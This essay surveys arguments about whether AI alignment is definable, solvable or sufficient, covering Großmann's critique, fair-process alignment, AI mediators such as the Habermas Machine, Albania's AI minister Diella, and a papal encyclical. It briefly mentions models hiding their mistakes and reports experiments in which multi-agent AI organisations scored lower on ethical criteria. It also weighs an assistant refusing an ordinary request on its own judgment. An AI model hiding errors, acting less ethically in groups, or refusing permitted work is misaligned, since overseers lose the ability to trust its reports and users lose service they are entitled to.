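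Legitimacy is a further difficulty. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutions all fail to give enough reason to think an AI system's answer is right, or to accept it as politically legitimate (summarised in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, 2025). A constitution can be thoughtful and well written without giving a user in Nairobi or Lima any say in it.

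### Whether alignment has a definite target

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) thinks such difficulties will persist whatever method is used. He claims that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can solve it in general even where it is defined, and that solving it would not be enough to make AI safe.

His argument for the first claim begins with the idea that a system is misaligned whenever its actions lead to something bad. Under that definition, people can only identify misalignment afterwards. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its makers would have been delighted. If Transformers later caused a disaster, the same act would count as misaligned, although nothing about the system had changed.

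Developers have to fix an AI system's goals before training it, but people want conflicting things, and what they want changes over time. AI systems can cause some of that change. People who get used to taking advice from machines may come to accept machines making decisions they would once have kept for themselves. If a developer then asked them whether the system was behaving well, they would answer more favourably, partly because the system had changed what they find acceptable.

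Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, give a different reason to doubt that there is one target. Researchers use "alignment" for three aims: reliably doing what developers want, avoiding harm to society, and keeping highly capable future systems from taking control. Progress on one can hinder another. Making a model invent fewer facts serves the first two aims, but it also makes the model more competent, which worries some researchers who care most about the third. People should therefore say which kind of alignment they mean. Each kind may still be well defined, and Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as restricting a system to a list of approved actions.

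The best-developed reply accepts that people disagree about values. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) presents a proposal he developed with Geoff Keeling, also at Google, to align AI with principles produced by a fair process. He argues that the popular goal of "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance when a system serves several parties, and that its usual justification is of the wrong kind. When a landlord's chatbot talks to a tenant about repairs, for example, helping one may mean helping the other less. A fair process would give both reason to accept the principle the chatbot follows.

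Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with that of defining a fair process. He is right that the second problem remains, but it may well be easier. Landlords and tenants who will never agree about rents can often agree that a panel should hear from both sides and publish its reasons. People can also recognise some unfair processes, such as landlords writing the rules alone, without a theory of fairness. By that standard, a research paper that doesn't state whose values it used has an obvious fault that its authors could correct now.

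### What it would mean to solve it

Großmann supports his second claim with mathematical limits. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can check every program for certain kinds of behaviour, and that checking even simple properties of some neural networks can take an impractical amount of computing. These are worst-case results, like Shalizi's estimate for planning an economy, so particular cases may be much easier. Engineers can also restrict a system to make it easier to check.

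Großmann argues that rare failures add up. If a system handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million, it fails 100 times a day. One reply is that approximate alignment is good enough, and Großmann agrees that it is for many uses. A hundred clumsy poems a day are harmless, but a hundred wrong drug doses could kill people, so whether a failure rate is acceptable can depend on the use.

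A more ambitious reply is Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a model of the world, a written safety requirement and a program that checks one against the other. Großmann answers that the guarantee depends on the quality of the model and the requirement. That is true, but bridge engineers also rely on assumptions, about wind and traffic, and they still build safe bridges by limiting the load and inspecting the structure. Großmann's claim is therefore strongest for systems that act in open-ended settings, where nobody knows what conditions to expect.

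Großmann's conclusion matters most to people who expect a solution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers extinction from AI a real possibility, wants to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. If Großmann is right, that might never happen. He fears that people waiting for a solution will put off other measures that are already needed.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also gives up the idea of a final solution and suggests asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". In his account, misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from people's inability to see what a system is doing, or from a conflict between the people it affects. A company can reduce one of these problems without reducing the others. For example, OpenAI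 could remove the thumbs-up signal and still not know whether its next model was hiding its mistakes, and even with better monitoring it would still have to decide how to treat the landlord and the tenant.

### When every assistant does its job

Großmann's third claim is that well-aligned systems can cause harm together. Suppose a town council invites comments on a new road and usually gets 200. This year 20,000 people ask an AI assistant to write their comment. Every assistant does what its user wants, and every comment is polite and accurate. If each takes five minutes to read, the council has about 1,670 hours of reading instead of 17, and the residents beside the road may wait months for anyone to read their comments.

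He also cites experiments in which groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, behaved worse than single agents. In one, which used models trained to follow Claude's constitution, organisations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored lower on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the experiments showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand, so the groups may have revealed faults that were already there, whereas the council's problem does not depend on such faults.

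The more good results people include in the meaning of alignment, the closer it comes to being sufficient, but the harder it is to specify in advance. A defender could say that a truly aligned assistant would consider the council too, and refuse to write the 20,000th comment. To do that, the assistant would have to know how many others had written, how the council handles its post, and whether this resident's point was new. It would also be denying one citizen a service it had given to 19,999 others.

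Großmann still regards alignment as an important way to control risk, but he also wants developers to work directly with institutions when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public service. A council, for example, could group comments that make the same point or ask residents to speak at a meeting, and neither would require retraining the AI agents.

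## Giving human problems to more capable AI systems

A council that struggles to read 20,000 comments might hope that AI systems will soon be clever enough to work out what to do about the road. Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence and then "everything else" rests on the same hope on a larger scale. AI systems have improved so quickly that the hope deserves a serious test. Greater intelligence might remove every limit on technical problem-solving, or only some of them.

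### Mathematics and software

Mathematics provides the best evidence that limits can disappear. The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems on a set of problems called FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, is research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

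The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in between. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best system of 2025 had solved every one of them without getting credit, its score would have been at most 47%.

This result counts against the view that machines cannot do research-level reasoning. But it also fits Recht's claim that whatever makes a task easy to score makes it easy to automate, because FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems and knew what would count as solving them.

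Software is a useful comparison because a programmer can check whether code runs, but other people decide whether the finished program is worth using. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They measured coding activity by counting commits, or saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding assistants that work alongside the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%.

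The explanation they favour is that people still have to do some of the work, such as testing a program and deciding what it should do. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, they can't replace each other at all, and at high values they are nearly interchangeable. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If coding and human work matter equally at the start, then:

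output = (½ × coding⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Setting everything to 1 before the AI tools arrive gives these results:

| Coding | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.8 (a rise of 180%) | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

The equal weights are an assumption for the example, but the second row comes fairly close to the observed rise in releases. Beyond that row, extra coding adds almost nothing, but doubling the human work as well nearly doubles output. A company in this position would gain more from a second tester than from a better coding agent.

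However, the estimate describes the tools developers were using at the time. If a later system can also test the program and talk to customers, some of the human work becomes AI work and the ceiling rises. So the study gives good evidence of a bottleneck but can't show that the bottleneck is permanent.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage. The flat usage is weaker evidence than it seems that the new apps haven't helped people, because people have limited time for apps, and a better calendar may replace a worse one without increasing total use. Finding out whether users are better off would require asking them or observing what they can now do, which is harder than counting downloads.

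### Amodei's list of limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects a great deal from AI but has also explained what could hold it back. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested asking how much difference extra intelligence makes to a task, and what else becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He listed five things:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals in an experiment grow at their own pace |
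| The need for data | Physicists have plenty of theories about particles and too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are |
| Constraints from humans | Laws, habits and governments can slow or stop an invention that works |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei thought intelligence would make it possible to get around most of these limits over time. For example, a researcher who has to wait for mice to grow old may invent a test that uses cells in a dish instead. He therefore expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which would be an enormous change even with all five limits still in place.

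He was less confident about subjects that involve more people. He thought AI was more likely to invent new technologies than to end inequality, because an economy is complicated and full of human constraints. He doubted that AI could solve the problem of planning a socialist economy, and added that governments shouldn't hand economic policy over to it even if it could. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would naturally advance democracy and peace the way he expected it to advance health.

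He makes these substantial exceptions despite having good reasons to be enthusiastic. His list is strongest on the later steps of problem-solving. More intelligence can improve a model, find an option nobody had considered and calculate a plan faster. His point about the need for data partly covers local knowledge, since even a brilliant adviser has to learn somehow that the family who bought the peppermint ice cream is away.

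The fourth limit combines things that people should treat differently. A rule that delays a safe drug because two offices use different forms is an obstacle, and everyone would gain if an AI system found a way round it. A patient's refusal to join a drug trial is also a constraint from a human, but a doctor would be wrong to find a way round it. Amodei partly recognised the difference when he said that a well-aligned AI would respect such constraints. Still, calling something a constraint assumes that a goal is already in place, and the list has no separate entry for disagreement about the goal.

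### When better options end a disagreement

People who expect more from intelligence can answer that many disagreements about goals are really about scarcity. If AI made school transport very cheap, for example, Boston could give each school its own buses and let every school start at a convenient hour. Officials wouldn't need to decide whose sleep mattered more. Alvin Weinberg hoped for inventions of this kind, and a very capable AI system might produce many of them.

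This is probably the strongest argument for giving social problems to more capable systems, but it works better for some disputes than for others. Better pain relief might reduce the number of dying patients who ask a doctor to end their lives, but some would still ask, and people would still disagree about whether the doctor may do so. Some things, such as being top of the class, also can't become plentiful however rich a city becomes, because people want them for the rank they confer.

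A bolder reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system could discover the right goals too, as it discovers proofs. A follower of Hume will say there are no right goals to discover. Even if Hume was wrong and some moral questions have correct answers, people would have trouble telling when a machine had found one. A mathematician can check a long proof without being as clever as the system that wrote it, because a simple program can verify every line, but nobody has a similar program for checking an argument about assisted dying.

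An AI system could still contribute by explaining its reasons, which could change people's minds as a good philosopher's arguments do. But other people might read the same reasons and not be persuaded. They may have missed the point, or the system may have made a mistake, and its scores in mathematics don't show which. A government that acted on the system's conclusion anyway would also need to give them some other reason to accept the decision.

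### An AI mediator for groups

Some researchers have therefore tried using AI to help people reach their own conclusions. Tessler and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, described such a system in the journal *Science*, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It drafts a statement that the members of a small group can agree on, roughly as follows:

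1. Each person writes down an opinion on a question of public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes, and the draft that wins this simulated election goes to the group.
5. The members write criticisms of the draft, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement.

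The third step keeps a minority's ranking separate until the vote, whereas the usual way of training a chatbot gives each answer one score for everybody. As with a points system, adding or removing a losing draft can sometimes change the winner, but this matters little when the drafts are only suggestions and the group can criticise the result.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one comparison, a member of the group acted as mediator and also wrote a statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, and rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, group members' views were often closer together than before. The researchers found that the revised statements took critics' views into account while still reflecting the majority's. They replicated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly whose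 members resembled the British population.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional mediator might have done better than the machine. Language models also write smoothly, so some of the preference may have been for good prose. The researchers acknowledged that their system doesn't check facts or keep a discussion on its subject. If five people share a false belief about crime, the system can therefore produce a well-written statement of that belief.

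Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, told the *Guardian* of two further concerns. Some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement, even though the decision could affect them most. And people who use the machine don't get the chance to explain their feelings to one another, which is one way they come to understand an opponent. Habermas wanted citizens to reach agreement by talking, but in this procedure they communicate mostly through a computer.

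A statement can also win support by being vague. Drivers and parents may both endorse "safer streets that work for everyone" without helping the council decide whether to close the road. Researchers could test for this by giving the final statements to outsiders and asking which policies each one rules out. If a statement rules out nothing, the group's agreement on it is of little use.

The experiments asked people for their opinion of a text, and nobody lost a short cut or a good start time as a result. They are decent evidence that a machine can help strangers find wording they agree on, but very little evidence about whether people would accept a decision that went against them.

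### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI virtual assistant called Diella would become minister for public procurement, the process by which a government chooses suppliers. No one had yet shown that it could do the job. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the plan at the time was for Diella to assess every bid independently and for tenders to become "100% free of corruption".

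Diella started as a chatbot that helped citizens use a government website. The national information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that parliament approved the new cabinet on 18 September 2025, after watching a pre-recorded video in which Diella's avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, said it had no personal ambitions or interests. As a minister, Diella had no building, staff or budget, and the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

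Rama had a sensible reason for wanting a machine. He called Albania "a nation of cousins", where it is hard to deal fairly because everyone knows someone, and a computer program has no relatives or friends to favour. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. According to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, Rama also said that Diella would only process data quickly and would not be responsible for final decisions. This is a much smaller job than judging every bid. Diella was supposed to make officials less tempting to bribe, but they would still make the final decisions.

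AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, then came under investigation. In December 2025, Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* reported that anti-corruption prosecutors were accusing the agency's director and deputy director of working with criminals to control tenders. Prosecutors suspect that officials rigged contracts worth tens of millions of euros in return for bribes. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* noted that the two officials and two company owners faced charges, that prosecutors had not yet indicted anybody, and that the development of Diella was not one of the suspect contracts. A month later, ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform itself for wrongdoing.

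The investigation shows why scoring bids impartially may not be enough, though it doesn't show that an AI system became corrupt or even that it failed. One allegation is that people abducted and threatened a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw from a tender. Suppose an honest firm would have bid €8 million for a job and a favoured firm bids €10 million. If threats drive out the honest firm, an impartial program will compare the remaining bids and choose the favoured firm. The same happens if an official writes requirements that only one company can meet.

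AI could help with some of this. A program that scans thousands of old contracts might find that one ministry's tenders repeatedly attract only one bidder, or that the same three firms take turns winning. But somebody has to act on what it finds. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told journalists that if the institutions using such tools lack integrity, AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

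In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, concluded that nobody could say what role Diella had played in tenders during its first year. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, an Albanian digital expert, called Diella an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court to decide who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

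Rama remains as ambitious as before. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that at a forum in Paris on 10 November 2026 he set the goal of running public procurement entirely with AI. A week later he attended the launch of a new centralised procurement system. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* explains that a central office will buy goods and services for state institutions and use AI to analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so firms won't have to gather the same papers for every bid.

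At the launch Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he promised that the process would be "manually auditable" and that losing firms could check every page. This is an improvement on promising that the machine would be incorruptible, because a firm that suspects cheating will have something to inspect. It will help most if the government publishes its scoring rules before the bids arrive and names an official who must answer complaints.

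An inexpensive test would be to give the new system several hundred old tenders, including some that courts have found to be rigged, with the bidders' names removed. If it picked out most of the rigged ones without too many false alarms, Albanians would have a reason to trust it with more. Until somebody does this, Diella's record is weak evidence about whether AI can improve procurement.

### Who decides an AI's morality

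The Albanian government presented Diella as free of human officials' prejudices. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter to the Church and the wider public), Pope Leo XIV warns about such claims. He thinks AI can do much good, and says technology is neither inherently evil nor a solution to humanity's problems in itself. He objects to what his predecessor Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape people's decisions. People then judge everything else by the standard of technology instead of judging technology itself.

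His argument about AI has several steps:

1. Every technical tool contains choices about what to measure, what to ignore and what to optimise, so no tool is morally neutral.
2. People therefore have to examine how a system works and what view of human beings its designers built into it, as well as whether somebody is using it for a good purpose.
3. When a system decides who deserves a job or a loan and nobody answers for the decision, an injustice can look like an objective result, which makes it hard to challenge.
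4. Aligning AI with human values doesn't solve this if a few companies choose the values. A more moral AI is "not enough if that morality is determined by a few".
5. So people must be able to discuss the values openly, and communities should help to set the standards instead of only checking compliance afterwards.

The medical algorithm that used spending as a proxy for need is a good example of the first three steps. Its forecasts looked accurate even though they were unfair, and a patient could hardly have objected without knowing that it predicted spending rather than need.

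The encyclical is religious throughout, but a reader can accept this argument without sharing its faith. The argument also doesn't depend on Leo's view, which many researchers would dispute, that AI systems understand nothing of what they produce. Even if a company's model understood ethics better than most people, its users would have had no part in choosing its values. Leo admits that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, so it helps that his main point is about who holds power.

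He goes further and asks people to reject the assumption that technical power automatically confers "the right to govern". Few technologists would defend that assumption if asked directly. But a government can still act on it without saying so, for example by adopting a company's system because it scores well and letting the company decide what counts as a good score.

Leo also thinks that treating efficiency as the highest measure leads people to see themselves as projects to optimise, and to value intelligence above affection, will and relationships. He compares this to an ecosystem in which one species grows at the expense of the rest. Neth gives a similar example of people who pursue happiness until they have no beauty left, but Leo would object to pursuing any single good without limit, even a perfectly measurable one. Leo's examples of care include reading a story to a child. A machine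 could read the story more fluently, but few parents would consider that an improvement.

Leo wants politics to be able to slow things down when necessary, but delay can also do harm. If a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a month, six months of consultation would mean 6,000 preventable deaths. He asks for a slower pace only "at times", and his case is more persuasive for a program that decides who receives a benefit than for one that searches for a malaria drug. Political control can also concentrate power, as Tabaku feared in Albania. Leo partly answers this by relying on local communities and independent oversight as well as governments, though he says little about what should happen when a community and a government disagree.

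### Whether AI can help people take part

Those who expect AI to help people deliberate can accept most of Leo's argument and draw a more hopeful conclusion from it. If communities should take part in decisions, people who are busy, shy or unused to official language must be able to take part too. Oregon's community meetings on health care and Boston's survey of parents both fell short of this. An AI interviewer could talk to a cleaner in her own language at ten at night, ask her to clarify her answers, and add her view to everyone else's.

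They can also answer the worry about a few companies choosing an AI's morality. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine starts from the participants' opinions, and the participants can reject its draft. It doesn't need a view on assisted dying to help a group write down what its members agree on. Its makers therefore have less influence than the makers of a chatbot that tells each user what is right.

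The makers still have some influence, because they decide how to combine the rankings and what counts as a successful statement. It is at least possible to measure this influence. A council could give the same residents' opinions to two mediators from different companies. If one statement was for closing the street and the other was for leaving it open, residents would know that the choice of mediator had affected the result.

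Leo would probably reply that deliberation is more than a way of producing a text. He worries that people who get used to simulated conversation may lose the desire for real relationships, and residents who send their opinions to a machine may never meet the neighbours they disagree with. Garson's point about empathy is similar. But a town could use the machine to find out what people think and draft a few options, then hold a meeting where people argue about those options in person.

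Researchers could test this by randomly assigning towns that face a similar decision to hold ordinary meetings, use only the AI mediator, or use the mediator first and then meet. A year later, the researchers would ask the people who had lost whether they thought they'd had a fair hearing and whether they accepted the result. Officials would learn much more from this than from another comparison of which statement people prefer.

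Even a very good AI mediator can't help people with a choice they haven't been offered. If a council asks residents which of two routes a new road should take, the mediator may find a statement about the routes that nearly everyone supports. Residents who don't want a road at all need to be able to change the question, and the council has to agree to this beforehand.
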